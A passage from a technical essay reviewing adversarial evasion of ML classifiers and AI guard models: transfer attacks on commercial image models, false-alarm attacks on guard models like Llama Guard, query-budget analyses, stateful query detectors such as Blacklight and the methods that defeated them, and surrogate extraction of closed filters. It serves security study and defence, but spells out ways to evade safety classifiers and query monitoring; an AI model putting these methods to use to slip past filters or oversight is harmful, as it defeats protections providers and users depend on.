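The alteration in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* did not depend on any model's weights. If an attack already gets past a system at least 83% of the time, rehearsal can multiply its success rate by at most 1.2, so keeping weights secret does little against attacks of this kind.

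Models such as gpt-oss-safeguard receive the deployer's written policy with each input. Whether an input that passes under one policy also passes under another depends on why it passed. If the model didn't recognise a disguised request for a password, it will probably miss the request under any policy that forbids phishing. If the input fitted an exception in the policy that the attacker rehearsed with, it may be caught wherever that exception is missing. *One Word Opens the Gate* (2026) supports the second explanation, because it found that one defence held or failed depending on the wording of the case that the policy allowed. That result doesn't show how often inputs transfer between policies, but it suggests that a private policy protects a deployer only if it differs from public ones in substance.

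### Preprocessing and other checks

Preprocessing can protect a deployment well if attackers can't reproduce it. But an attacker who knew about the blur Miao and colleagues tried on Chrome's screenshots could include it in the search for an input that beats the model.

Magika reads only 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file. Nasr and colleagues gave the private model slightly different sections and kept their positions secret. This greatly reduced transfer from any one substitute model, but an attacker who trained up to 4,096 substitutes, each with different positions, could raise the success rate above 90%. Sending test files to the target to narrow down the positions reduced the work the attack required.

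Scrambling files with a secret key worked much better. Before the private model received a file, Nasr and colleagues scrambled the bytes with one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten. They trained the model on scrambled files, so it could still recognise their types, but an attacker without the key could not reproduce what the model received. Even an attack that used 512 substitute models and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. They suspect that some of those successes were ordinary mistakes caused by changing so many bytes. If so, s was close to m, and the public copy gave the attacker little help.

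The scrambling added less than a microsecond per file, and Gmail now uses it. Nasr and colleagues caution that it may work less well for other tasks, because file types have unusually distinct patterns that survive scrambling. Scrambling also doesn't stop an attacker from searching for inputs that evade detection by sending files to Gmail. Where scrambling works, giving each deployment its own key would make the deployments differ from each other as well as from the public copy.

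Other checks help most when they have different weaknesses from the model. Suppose a second check misses half of everything that gets past the model, whether or not the attacker rehearsed it. In the example with 1,000 deployments, m falls from 2% to 1% and s from 60% to 30%. The gain from rehearsal is still a factor of 30, but 300 deployments miss the rehearsed email instead of 600. If the same alteration beats both the model and the second check, the second check adds almost no protection.

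Commercial antivirus products combine many checks, and their results vary widely. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) altered malware to evade an open classifier called EMBER, then ran it through VirusTotal, which at the time used 70 antivirus engines. Most of the top ten products resisted the altered files, but some others missed them fairly consistently. The products differ from EMBER in both their models and their other checks, so the test can't show which difference protected the ones that resisted. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) attacked a chain of filters around a chatbot and achieved a 33% success rate with no access to the target, compared with 71% with query access.

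### Transfer to unrelated models

Inputs altered to evade one model sometimes also evade models that share no weights with it. Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, using the older, text-based phishing classifier in Google's Chrome. They altered 305 phishing pages that the classifier had caught until all of them got past it, then tried some of the altered pages on TrafficLight, a closed product from Bitdefender.

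They ran the search three times, with different amounts of knowledge about Google's classifier. TrafficLight had caught 32 of the original pages, so the researchers used the altered versions of those 32 for the test:

| What the search used | Altered pages that passed TrafficLight |
|---|---|
| Google's rules and their weights | 0 of 32 |
| Google's rules without the weights | 16 of 32 |
| Only the scores from Google's classifier | 26 of 32 |

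The search that used the most knowledge of Google's classifier produced the pages that transferred worst to TrafficLight. It made a few small changes aimed at particular rules that TrafficLight apparently did not depend on. The search that used only scores had to change more of each page, and more of those changes also affected TrafficLight's results. An attacker with the weights could make broader changes too, but the quickest way to beat the public copy may produce an input that works only on that copy.

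The 26 successes out of 32, or 81%, also make rehearsal look more valuable than it was. TrafficLight had missed the other 273 original pages without any alteration, so m was about 90%. A transfer rate measured only on attacks that the target would otherwise catch, t, has to be converted before it can be compared with m:

s = m + (1 − m) × t

This assumes the alterations never cause the target to catch a page it would otherwise have missed. With m at 90% and t at 81%, s is 98%, so even the best of the three searches made a page only 1.1 times as likely to pass.

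Later studies measured how much transfer depends on the similarity of the two models. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) ran 13,000 tests on image classifiers and found that attacks succeeded noticeably less often when the models differed in training data, design or the proportion of examples in each class. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, applied the same approach to five detectors of faked faces. Their strongest attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on the model it was made on, and 89.8% of the time on detectors with a different design but the same training data. On images from another dataset, it succeeded about 65% of the time when the designs matched and 67% when they differed. The detectors were already less accurate on that dataset, so they would probably have misclassified some of those images without the attack.

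More recent attacks transfer even to large commercial models. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered photographs so that AI models would describe a different scene. They found the alterations using only three public image encoders, which turn pictures into numbers, without querying the target models. The attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten leading commercial models, compared with averages of 0.6% to 65.5% for six earlier methods.

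The researchers then asked two of the commercial models to judge whether images were unsafe, which gives values for both m and s:

| Model | Unsafe images missed before alteration (m) | Missed after alteration (s) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.7% | 90.9% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% | 99.0% | 2.9 |

Neither company has published its model's weights, so here s is the chance of missing an image prepared on unrelated public encoders. Keeping the weights secret did not prevent the attack. When the researchers made the alterations less visible by halving the maximum change to each pixel, average success at changing the described scene fell from 81.4% to 47.7% across six of the models. An attacker who also trains a surrogate on the target's own answers may do better.

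### Harmless images that a guard model blocks

Public weights also let an attacker make a defensive model block things it should allow. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied guard models, which screen the text and images people send to an AI service. The attacker slightly alters harmless pictures, such as street scenes or pet photos, and posts them online. When people use these pictures in ordinary requests, such as asking for an edit, the guard model rejects the requests as unsafe.

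Shi and colleagues tested four open guard models. An attacker could not know what people would ask for, so the researchers wrote ten realistic requests for each picture and kept them out of the search for alterations. At the larger of two alteration sizes, the models wrongly blocked between 76% and 86% of these requests. The attacker could also choose the false label. On Llama Guard 3 Vision, a guard model from Meta, about 80% of attempts to have a harmless picture labelled as violent crime succeeded.

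The models blocked almost none of these requests before the alterations, but only because the researchers had removed pictures and requests that caused false alarms. The results therefore don't provide a gain comparable to s/m. The study does show that an attacker with the weights can cause false alarms on pictures that would otherwise pass.

These images, made to trigger one guard model, triggered another only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time, probably because the models use different image encoders. Nie and colleagues achieved far more transfer, but they searched several encoders at once and designed their attack to work on unfamiliar models. Shi and colleagues did not try to increase transfer, and they point out that a company attacking a competitor would not want its own guard model to block the same images. An attacker who did want transfer might achieve more.

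Ordinary preprocessing gave limited protection. At the smaller alteration size, the success rate against Llama Guard 3 Vision fell from 78.4% to 71.2% after JPEG compression, 67.0% after blurring and 61.4% after smoothing. Compression matters most in practice because many websites compress uploaded pictures.

Each altered picture affects only the requests that include it, so the direct damage depends on how many people use the pictures. The operator's reaction could do more harm. An operator who receives many complaints about false alarms may raise the threshold or switch the guard model off. Raising the threshold increases m for every kind of harmful input, so an attacker could use harmless pictures to help unrehearsed attacks get through.

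## What the same search costs through a hosted service

An attacker who cannot download a model can still send altered inputs to the provider and see which ones get past the model. But the provider receives every attempt, and it can limit how many it answers or close the account. How much protection this gives depends mostly on how many attempts the model flags and how easily the attacker can replace a closed account.

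### Searching with answers alone

Without the weights, an attacker has to work out from the model's answers how to change an input, and each answer reveals very little. On a classifier for small images, Eykholt and colleagues found that projected gradient descent, which uses the weights, needed an average of 7 queries to find a misclassified image, while Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores, needed 63.

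The search is slower still if the service returns only a verdict. The attacker typically starts with a harmful image that the model flags and a harmless one that it passes, then blends them in different proportions until one blend only just passes. The attacker sends many slightly different versions of that blend, and the pattern of passes and failures shows roughly which changes would bring the image closer to the harmful original without getting it flagged. The attacker makes a small change in that direction and repeats the process until the image looks like the original but still passes.

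The earliest attack of this kind, the Boundary Attack, needed more than 100,000 queries to work reliably, and later methods cut that number by a factor of 10 to 1,000, according to *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023).

Scores help attackers because they change even when the verdict does not. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) ran one search method with and without access to scores. On small images, the median search took 1,961 queries with scores and 6,447 without. On larger photographs, it took 10,213 with scores, while fewer than half of the searches without scores finished within 100,000 queries. A provider can therefore slow attackers by returning only verdicts, but honest developers then lose the scores they need to set their own thresholds.

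Rate limits set a minimum time for a search. The free tier of OpenAI's moderation service allows 5,000 requests a day, so 100,000 queries would take 20 days. Limits for paying customers can be much looser. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, noted that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 queries a minute and charged $1.50 per thousand, so 100,000 queries would have taken less than an hour and cost $150. A search that needs only 2,000 queries fits within a day under either limit, so rate limits meant for ordinary customers do little to slow the more efficient methods.

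### The cost of being flagged

Debenedetti and colleagues argue that researchers have measured the wrong thing by counting all queries equally. A social platform hardly notices a user who uploads hundreds of holiday photos, but it may suspend one who uploads ten indecent images. They propose this measure instead:

cost = total queries × basic cost per query + flagged queries × extra cost per flag

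They then counted the flags that existing attacks would cause. They used a model that recognises everyday objects and treated a query as flagged if the model still gave the answer that the attacker wanted to avoid. These are the medians for attacks that see only verdicts and aim for the same size of alteration:

| Attack | Share of queries flagged | Flagged queries | All queries |
|---|---|---|---|
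| HopSkipJump | 54% | 953 | 1,752 |
| Sign-OPT | 53% | 1,528 | 2,873 |
| Boundary Attack | 84% | 3,843 | 4,555 |
| OPT | 51% | 4,975 | 9,731 |

Much of the waste comes from how these attacks find the point where the verdict changes. Suppose there are 1,000 blends between the harmless image and the harmful one. The quickest method is to test the middle blend, discard half of the range and repeat. This takes about ten queries, but the model flags about half of them. An attacker who starts at the harmless end and moves one blend at a time needs about 500 queries on average, but the model flags only the last one. A compromise is to move 32 blends at a time until the first flag, then go back and search the last 32 one by one. This takes about 32 queries, and the model flags two of them.

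The best choice depends on the price of a flag. This table gives the average cost of each method, counting an unflagged query as 1:

| Method | If a flagged query costs 10 | If it costs 100 | If it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the range each time | 55 | 505 | 5,005 |
| Large steps, then small ones | 50 | 230 | 2,030 |
| One blend at a time | 510 | 600 | 1,500 |

Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt existing attacks around the cautious methods and cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The redesigned OPT attack achieved the largest cut, but it made about 350 times as many unflagged queries as the original. A version with large and small steps cut flagged queries by a factor of four and made less than five times as many unflagged ones. The best trade-off came from a variant of an attack called RayS, which cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.8 and also made slightly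 fewer unflagged ones.

Unflagged queries use up an attacker's resources more slowly than flagged ones, but a large enough number can use up more than the flags they avoid. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) gives the example of an attack that makes a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. If a platform closes an account after ten violations, the flagged queries use up 10 accounts. If it also limits each account to 2,400 posts a day, and the attacker opens a new account whenever one reaches that limit, the unflagged queries use up about 400.

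Their method lets the attacker set how much worse a flagged query is than an unflagged one. If both count equally, the search halves the range. If a flagged query counts nine times as much, the search tests a point one-tenth of the way from the harmless end, where a flag is less likely. When the attacker sends many variants of one image, the method now starts them from a point further inside the harmless region, so the model flags fewer of them, and the calculation gives more weight to the flagged ones. In some settings, these changes improved on earlier methods by up to 40%.

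### One search, offline and hosted

Debenedetti and colleagues also tested RayS on a commercial detector of indecent images, using 200 pictures that another filter had classified as indecent. The original attack needed 225 queries per picture, and the detector flagged 172 of them. The redesigned attack needed 311, but the detector flagged only 79. The alterations were noticeable, partly because a real service accepts only ordinary image files, in which each colour value has just 256 levels, so an attacker cannot make very small changes. People could still recognise what the pictures showed.

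We can turn these counts into a budget using invented figures. Suppose the service closes an account at its seventh flag in one day, a new account costs $5, and each hosted query takes ten seconds. Also suppose that a copy of the model on the attacker's own computer handles 100 queries a second.

| | Private copy | Hosted, original search | Hosted, redesigned search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 225 | 225 | 311 |
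| Flags the provider can see | 0 | 172 | 79 |
| Accounts used in one sitting | 0 | 25 | 12 |
| Cost of accounts | $0 | $125 | $60 |
| Time in one sitting | 2 seconds | 38 minutes | 52 minutes |
| Time with one account, at six flags a day | 2 seconds | 29 days | 14 days |

For a single valuable image, $60 may be a reasonable price. But an attacker who wanted 1,000 altered images would need more than 11,000 accounts and about $56,000, even with the redesigned search. With the private copy, the attacker could produce them in 38 minutes, or less with gradients. Hosting therefore hinders attackers who need many separate searches much more than those who need only one success.

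The budget depends on flags carrying a penalty, but the detector in the experiment imposed none. Its customers are developers who send it indecent images as part of normal use, so a flag doesn't indicate bad intent. The assumed penalty comes from the rules of social platforms. Facebook's published policy, for example, restricted an account for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. From such rules, Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that a flagged query is 1,000 to 10,000 times as damaging to an attacker as an unflagged one.

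An attacker may be able to avoid most of the platform's flags by rehearsing elsewhere. If the platform relies on a scoring service that anyone can use, the attacker can open a developer account with that service, rehearse there without penalty and post only the finished image. OpenAI's moderation service is open to this kind of rehearsal because developers are expected to send it abusive content. The platform's own threshold and other checks may still catch the image.

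### Recognising a search in progress

A provider can also look for signs of the search. Someone working towards one evasive image sends hundreds of near-copies of it, which few ordinary users do. The provider can detect this pattern without knowing whether any single image is harmful.

Chen and colleagues built the earliest detector of this kind. A neural network, trained to give similar images similar lists, converts each image into a list of 256 numbers. The detector compares each new image with the 50 most similar ones from the same account. If the average difference is below a threshold, the provider closes the account. The researchers set the threshold so that the detector would wrongly flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

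Against this defence, the Boundary Attack needed about 14,700 queries to produce one evasive image and triggered 288 detections. A search called NES triggered 6,377. If every detection closes an account, even the Boundary Attack uses up 288 accounts for one image.

Chen and colleagues then tried to evade their own detector by disguising the queries. They rotated images, changed their brightness or passed them through a neural network trained to change their appearance without changing how the model classified them. With the neural network, which worked best, NES succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections per success.

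The detector kept a separate history for each account and cleared it after each detection, which left a serious gap. Li, Shan and colleagues found that the detector caught fewer than 2% of the individual queries in an attack. Attackers who continued from another account succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

Their own defence, Blacklight, compares each query with recent queries from all users. It first rounds an image's colour values to remove very small changes. It then hashes many short, overlapping strips of the image and keeps 50 of the hashes as a fingerprint. Nearly identical images share most of their strips, so their fingerprints largely match. If more than 25 hashes match those of an earlier image, Blacklight rejects the query. It mixes a secret random value into the hashes so that attackers cannot calculate the fingerprints themselves.

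Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight with five attacks on four image classifiers. It detected every attack, usually within two to seven queries, although detecting the Boundary Attack took 19 to 48. False alarms stayed below 0.1%. No attacker who kept going after a rejection succeeded within 100,000 queries. An attacker could instead stop after each rejection and wait for Blacklight to clear its records, but with a daily reset, the fastest attack would have taken about three years.

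### How attackers learned to avoid detection

An attacker can also learn about the detector from each rejection. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues used this information to defeat Blacklight and similar defences in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023). Their attack first sends images that differ by varying amounts to find how different two images must be for the service to accept both. It then continues the search with differences just above that limit. If the service still rejects a query, the attack tries another random variation.

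The researchers applied this strategy to six existing search methods and tested them on three defences that reject similar queries, including one built for a malware classifier. On every dataset, at least one method succeeded 99% of the time or more against each defence. Without it, the same methods had mostly failed, and none had beaten Blacklight, one of the three defences.

Getting past the Blacklight defence added little to the cost. On small images, NES needed about 1,540 queries with the defence in place and about 900 without it, a difference of less than a dollar at typical prices. In the most expensive case, with large photographs and a service that returned only labels, the difference was about $18.

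Making Blacklight stricter by raising its similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 increased false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million images. Every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time, because the attacks automatically adjusted to make their queries less alike.

Feng and colleagues also ran a small test on text, which matters more for phishing and abuse filters. Blacklight completely stopped an attack that replaces words with synonyms. A rough adaptation of their own strategy then succeeded 78% of the time but altered 20% of the words on average. The test used film reviews, which can survive that many changes, but a phishing email altered that much might no longer persuade anyone.

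### The replies of 2024 and 2026

In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) responded by examining the whole sequence of queries. Their system builds a graph by linking each new query to the most similar earlier ones. Ordinary queries are scattered, while an attacker's form a distinctive tree, with a cluster of variants around one image, then a step to a new image with its own cluster. The tree remains visible even if the attacker keeps each pair of images just different enough to be accepted.

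This cut the average success rate of the 2023 attacks to 4.08%, compared with 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA, another earlier defence. The system wrongly flagged 0.04% of harmless queries, which would mean about 4,000 false alarms a day on a service that handles 10 million queries daily. That is tolerable if the service only rejects the flagged query, but not if it closes the user's account.

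*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) focuses on false alarms. A detector based on similarity can mistake a security camera's many nearly identical frames for an attack. But an attacker, unlike a camera, chooses almost every query based on the model's last answer. The paper's system therefore collects similar queries and checks whether the model's scores for them are related over time.

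It detected up to 100% of attack sequences and remained effective against the 2023 strategy. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6%, compared with 42% for another recent defence on the same kind of test. These rates are for sequences of queries, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.04% from 2024. A provider that closed accounts on this evidence alone could lock out up to 6 in every 100 customers who send harmless sequences of similar images.

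Lee and colleagues also found a way to get past Blacklight that needed far fewer test queries than the 2023 strategy. Blacklight's fingerprints only approximate the similarity between two images, so an attacker can make changes that alter the fingerprint a lot and the picture very little.

The newer defences have been tested less severely than Blacklight eventually was. The 2023 strategy was designed to beat detectors that compare individual queries, not to hide a tree or a pattern in the scores. An attacker who knew about these checks could add misleading branches or choose some queries at random. This would make the search longer, but how much longer is unknown without a test.

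False alarms are also hard to predict from the usual test collections, which contain mostly unrelated pictures. Eykholt and colleagues ran Blacklight on about 132,000 images and voice commands from three such collections and found no false matches. Real traffic is far more repetitive. Thousands of people may post the same joke picture with different captions, and a mail filter receives the same newsletter addressed to thousands of subscribers. A provider would have to exempt such material, and attackers could then try to make their queries resemble it.

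### Should a defence assume unlimited queries?

Researchers disagree about how much credit such defences deserve. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined published defences and showed that attackers could easily get around most of them. They urged researchers to test every defence against an attacker who knows how it works and can query the model freely. Eykholt and colleagues quote their view that it is "not meaningful to restrict the computational power of an adversary artificially".

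Eykholt and colleagues, a group led by IBM researchers, think this standard has held the field back because it treats the model in isolation. In practice, the model is part of a system whose operators can monitor users and respond. The group compares this to a login page, which limits wrong passwords because unlimited guessing would eventually succeed. By the same reasoning, a defence that detects an attack in progress is useful even if the model remains easy to fool.

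To support this, they gave Blacklight a memory of only 50 queries and ran Square Attack 100 times on each of two models. Blacklight caught the search before it succeeded 76 times on an ordinary model and 87 times on one hardened against altered images. An attacker could push the suspicious queries out of Blacklight's memory by sending harmless ones in between, but this costs extra, and an attacker who underestimates the memory's size gets caught.

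The 2023 results weaken this argument. Attackers could learn enough about the detector's setup from its rejections, and this often delayed them by only a few hundred queries. However, Blacklight only refuses the query. A provider whose staff also investigated clusters of rejections might have noticed the attack in time.

Some real services also fall short of what Eykholt and colleagues recommend. In three of the four cases they reviewed from a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, attackers or testers could query the model freely, and the accounts mention no monitoring. It is fair to assume that an attacker can make unlimited queries to such a service.

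An attacker may know how a defence works without being able to send unlimited queries, and separating these two assumptions resolves part of the disagreement. Carlini and Wagner accepted this distinction in practice a year after the 2018 paper, when they helped to write *Stateful Detection*. Its defence relies entirely on the provider seeing the queries, and they tested it against attackers who knew about it. The history of Blacklight suggests that testing against such attackers is right for a hosted model. Its designers tried several ways to get past it and failed, but other researchers succeeded three years later.

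An open-weight model has to withstand the strongest version of the test, because attackers can search offline without limit and without being seen. Hosting the model gives the provider a chance to do better, but only if it monitors the queries.

### Many accounts

Nearly all the penalties a provider can impose fall on accounts, so they matter less when accounts are easy to replace. Chen and colleagues assumed that each account would have some real cost, such as a fee or a valid phone number or credit card. Li, Zhang and colleagues assumed that attackers could switch accounts at almost no cost. The original search in the budget above used 25 accounts, which cost $125 at $5 each. At 10 cents each, they would cost $2.50, and the penalty for being flagged would hardly matter.

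More efficient searches have also reduced the number of accounts an attacker needs. The 2019 detector cannot identify a search until an account has sent about 50 queries, so an attacker can send about that many from each new account undetected. When Chen and colleagues tested it, their best attack used up 97 accounts. Feng and colleagues later beat the same detector with 2 to 21 accounts, depending on the search method. Square Attack needed only two accounts because it took 67 queries on average.

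Comparing queries across all accounts closes this gap, because a near-copy is just as similar when it comes from a different user. Attackers can easily find out whether a provider does this by using a test that Feng and colleagues describe. The attacker sends an image repeatedly from one account until the service reacts, then sends it once from another. If the service reacts immediately, it is comparing queries across accounts.

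A shared record can also help the provider find accounts that belong to one attacker. If 25 new accounts all send variants of the same unusual picture, one person probably controls them, and the provider could close them all at once. The attacker would lose accounts that had not reached their flag limit, which would raise the cost of the search. But the provider would first have to be confident that these were not 25 people sharing a popular picture.

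Providers could instead make accounts harder to open, for example by checking identity documents. Each flag would then set the attacker back more, whatever search method they used. The checks would also turn away some legitimate users, including small organisations that need the defence but have no staff to handle an application.

None of these measures affects an attacker who prepares an input on another model and sends only the finished version, or one who uses ordinary-looking queries to copy the model and then searches the copy offline.

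### The privacy cost of remembering queries

A provider can recognise a search only if it keeps some record of earlier queries, and those queries may contain private emails, family photographs or confidential code. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that storing queries for longer than necessary creates a privacy risk, which was one reason their detector stored 256 numbers for each image rather than the image itself. Blacklight stores only hashes, which are hard to turn back into a picture, and it can delete them every day or two. The hashes for a million images take up about 2 gigabytes.

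Hashes do not remove the risk completely. Someone who had both the stored fingerprints and the secret value could calculate the fingerprint of a known picture and check whether any user had submitted that picture. Deleting the fingerprints and changing the secret value each day would limit such checks to recent queries.

But deleting records sooner also helps a patient attacker. The best attack on the 2019 detector triggered 97 detections. If the attacker could tell when a detection was coming and waited each time for the stored queries to expire, the whole search would take 97 times as long as the provider kept its records:

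| How long the provider keeps queries | Time needed to avoid every detection |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 days |
| 24 hours | 97 days |
| 100 hours | 404 days |

Fingerprints are also of limited use once a detector raises an alarm, because they can show that two queries were similar but not what either contained. A reviewer could not tell an attacker from a photographer uploading several edits of one picture. To investigate properly, the provider would have to keep the original queries at least briefly, which some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, may not be able to accept. A provider could offer them a service that stores nothing, but an attacker who managed to sign up for it could rehearse without leaving a record.

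## How attackers rehearse against closed models

A provider that monitors queries can make it hard for attackers to search for working attacks through its service, so they have good reason to rehearse elsewhere. They can train a surrogate model on a hosted model's answers and then search for attacks against the surrogate offline. If the model comes inside a product, they can obtain the product and test attacks on their own machines.

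### Copying a spam filter from its scores

Proofpoint, an American company that filters email for businesses, accidentally gave outsiders the material for a surrogate. When its software checked an email, it wrote spam scores into the headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. Senders would not usually see these scores, but when someone wrote to an address that did not exist, some customers' mail servers returned the email with the scores still attached.

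In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, Pearce and Landers (2019) of the firm Silent Break Security released code that exploited this leak. According to Eykholt and colleagues, Pearce and Landers sent many emails through the service and trained a surrogate on the emails and their scores. They could then use white-box methods on the surrogate to design emails that the real filter would score as harmless. OpenCVE (2020) reproduces the problem's entry in the public catalogue of software flaws.

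Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) accepted that the flaw affected every version of its email product but rated it low severity, at 3.7 out of 10. The surrogate imitated one engine, which filtered only spam, not malware. The leaked number was an interim score within that engine and did not directly decide what to block. The vast majority of customers also used a newer engine, which updated its scoring continuously and scored emails differently for each recipient, so an attacker cannot learn a single formula from it. Proofpoint also said it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and it told customers how to stop the returned emails and remove the scores.

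These are good reasons to expect that many emails designed on the surrogate would have failed, but Proofpoint gave no figure for how many its full system would have stopped. Most of the defences it listed were checks around the model and differences between recipients, which would also have protected customers if Proofpoint had published the engine's weights.

Hiding a model's scores does not prevent attackers from copying it. Eykholt and colleagues describe a test in which researchers at the antivirus company Kaspersky attacked their own malware detector using only its verdicts. They assumed that a customer's computer would extract a file's features and upload those instead of the file. They submitted features from harmless and malicious files, trained a surrogate model on those features and the resulting verdicts, and used it to produce samples that evaded detection.

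An attacker may not need to query the target to get a surrogate model. According to the *Create Proxy AI Model* entry in MITRE D3FEND's catalogue of attack techniques, an attacker can also train a surrogate on similar data or use a model that someone else has already trained. Nie and colleagues, for example, attacked commercial image models using only public encoders.

### Why a close copy can have different blind spots

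In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) imitated the filters of three commercial chatbot systems for less than $85 in query fees, with a rule-matching score above 0.92 out of 1. The score came from multiple-choice questions about values, so it measures whether the copy and the original usually make the same judgements. It does not directly measure whether the harmful inputs that the copy misses also get past the original, which an attacker needs to know.

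Suppose a hosted filter misses 20 of 1,000 phishing emails, and a surrogate gives the same verdict as the filter on 950 of them. That level of agreement is possible whether the two models share none of the filter's misses or all of them:

| | No misses in common | All of the filter's misses in common |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the filter misses | 20 | 20 |
| Emails the surrogate misses | 30 | 70 |
| Emails both miss | 0 | 20 |
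| Agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Share of the surrogate's misses that also pass the filter | 0% | 29% |

Misses are rare, so they have little effect on overall agreement between the surrogate and the filter. Altered emails add more uncertainty, because a surrogate trained on ordinary emails has no data on how the filter reacts to altered ones. The attacker can include altered emails in the training queries, but the provider then sees some of them and may flag them.

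A poor surrogate can still save an attacker a lot of money. Let t be the share of inputs that pass the hosted model among those that already pass the surrogate. If the attacker submits such inputs one by one until one passes, and each has the same independent chance, the average number of flags is:

flags per success = (1 − t) / t

The cautious search that Debenedetti and colleagues ran on a commercial image detector caused 79 flags per picture. An attacker who used a surrogate to find altered images would get the same number of flags per success if only one in 80 of those images also fooled the detector, and two flags per success if one in three did. Under the penalties assumed earlier, where a $5 account closes at its seventh flag, getting 1,000 altered images past the detector at the one-in-three rate would cost about $1,400 (286 accounts), compared with about $56,000 for the direct search.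 Training the surrogate would also cause flags, but the attacker pays for that only once.

This calculation overestimates the attacker's chances if the finds are not independent. When the surrogate and the target have different blind spots, many similar inputs may fail together. The attacker would probably notice after the target flagged a few of them and try a different kind of alteration.

### Running the closed product

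Companies that install a model on customers' machines also give it to any attacker willing to take it apart. Researchers extracted Chrome's phishing classifier this way, and others extracted Apple's NeuralHash. Apple announced in 2021 that it would use NeuralHash on customers' devices to check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before upload to iCloud.

An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes. NeuralHash is a perceptual hash, which gives similar pictures similar hashes, so that it can recognise a known image after someone has resized or compressed it. A neural network first turns the picture into a list of numbers, f. A fixed table, the hashing matrix, then turns the list into a string of ones and zeros, using one row of the table, r, for each digit:

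digit = 1 if r · f is above 0, otherwise 0

Here r · f means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. If f is (0.4, −0.1) and r is (1, 3), the total is 0.1 and the digit is 1. If a small change to the picture turns f into (0.4, −0.2), the total falls to −0.2 and the digit becomes 0.

For *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), researchers extracted both the network and the matrix from a Mac. They could then calculate hashes and gradients on their own hardware, as they could with a published model. They found that slight changes could give a picture a new hash, or the same hash as an unrelated picture. Apple never deployed the scanning system, so nobody knows how well its other safeguards would have worked.

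Extraction can expose detection rules as well as models. VPN Central's *Researchers decrypt Palo Alto Cortex XDR BIOC rules* reports that a team at InfoGuard Labs decrypted the rules that Cortex XDR, a security product from Palo Alto Networks, uses to recognise suspicious behaviour. The rules contained broad exceptions. Customers receive the rules automatically, so an attacker who found the exceptions first could have exploited them against many organisations. InfoGuard reported the problem in July 2025, and Palo Alto later fixed it, largely by removing the exceptions.

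An attacker can also keep trying inputs without taking the product apart. Eykholt and colleagues describe two fraudsters who beat a Chinese facial recognition system in 2018. They turned photographs of real people into lifelike moving images and used a modified phone to feed these to the app in place of the camera's picture. The recognition model was inside the app on their own phone, and the app appeared to allow unlimited attempts. The fraudsters used the resulting identities for a shell company that issued fake tax invoices.

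Attackers can now use AI to generate malware to test against a defense. In 2025, researchers from the security company Outflank trained an open-source language model for three months to write malware, and its output evaded Microsoft Defender about 8% of the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender*. That rate would be poor for an attacker who had to send every attempt to a victim, but one with a private installation of Defender can test the attempts there and discard the failures. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, a batch of 10 has a 57% chance of containing at least one that passes, and a batch of 28 has a 90% chance.

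Attackers can sometimes obtain a closed model because its owner secured it carelessly. Clearview AI, which supplies facial recognition to police forces, left source code and login credentials on a misconfigured server, where researchers from the firm SpiderSilk found them. Eykholt and colleagues note that an attacker could have used these to download information about the model and then attack a local copy with unlimited queries.

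### Services for testing malware

Someone who plans to infect many companies has to get past many antivirus products. Legitimate sites such as VirusTotal scan a file with dozens of them, but they share submitted files with security companies. Criminals therefore use counter-antivirus services, which run the same commercial products and promise not to tell the vendors.

Scan4You, which opened in 2009, was one of the largest services for testing malware against antivirus products. Trend Micro, a Japanese antivirus company, watched it for five years, and *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* gives its prices. A single scan with more than 35 products cost 15 cents, and $30 a month bought 100,000 scans. At the monthly rate, 225 scans would have cost about seven cents. Attackers who used it did not have to extract a model, hide from a provider or replace closed accounts.

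The service also had an API, so customers could build it into their own tools. The developer of Citadel, a malware kit that infected more than 11 million computers, connected it directly to Scan4You, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*. Another customer tested malware that thieves later used to steal about 40 million card numbers from shops across the United States, which cost one retailer about $292 million. The department does not show that these attacks would have failed without testing, but thousands of users found the service worth using.

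Running such a service takes a lot of work for modest returns. Scan4You's operators had to maintain some 40 antivirus products on separate virtual machines (simulated computers) and stop each product from reporting what it found. Trend Micro estimated the service's income at about $15,000 a month in 2013. Some gangs built private versions instead. Rove Digital, an Estonian group that made money from fake advertising clicks, had one by 2009.

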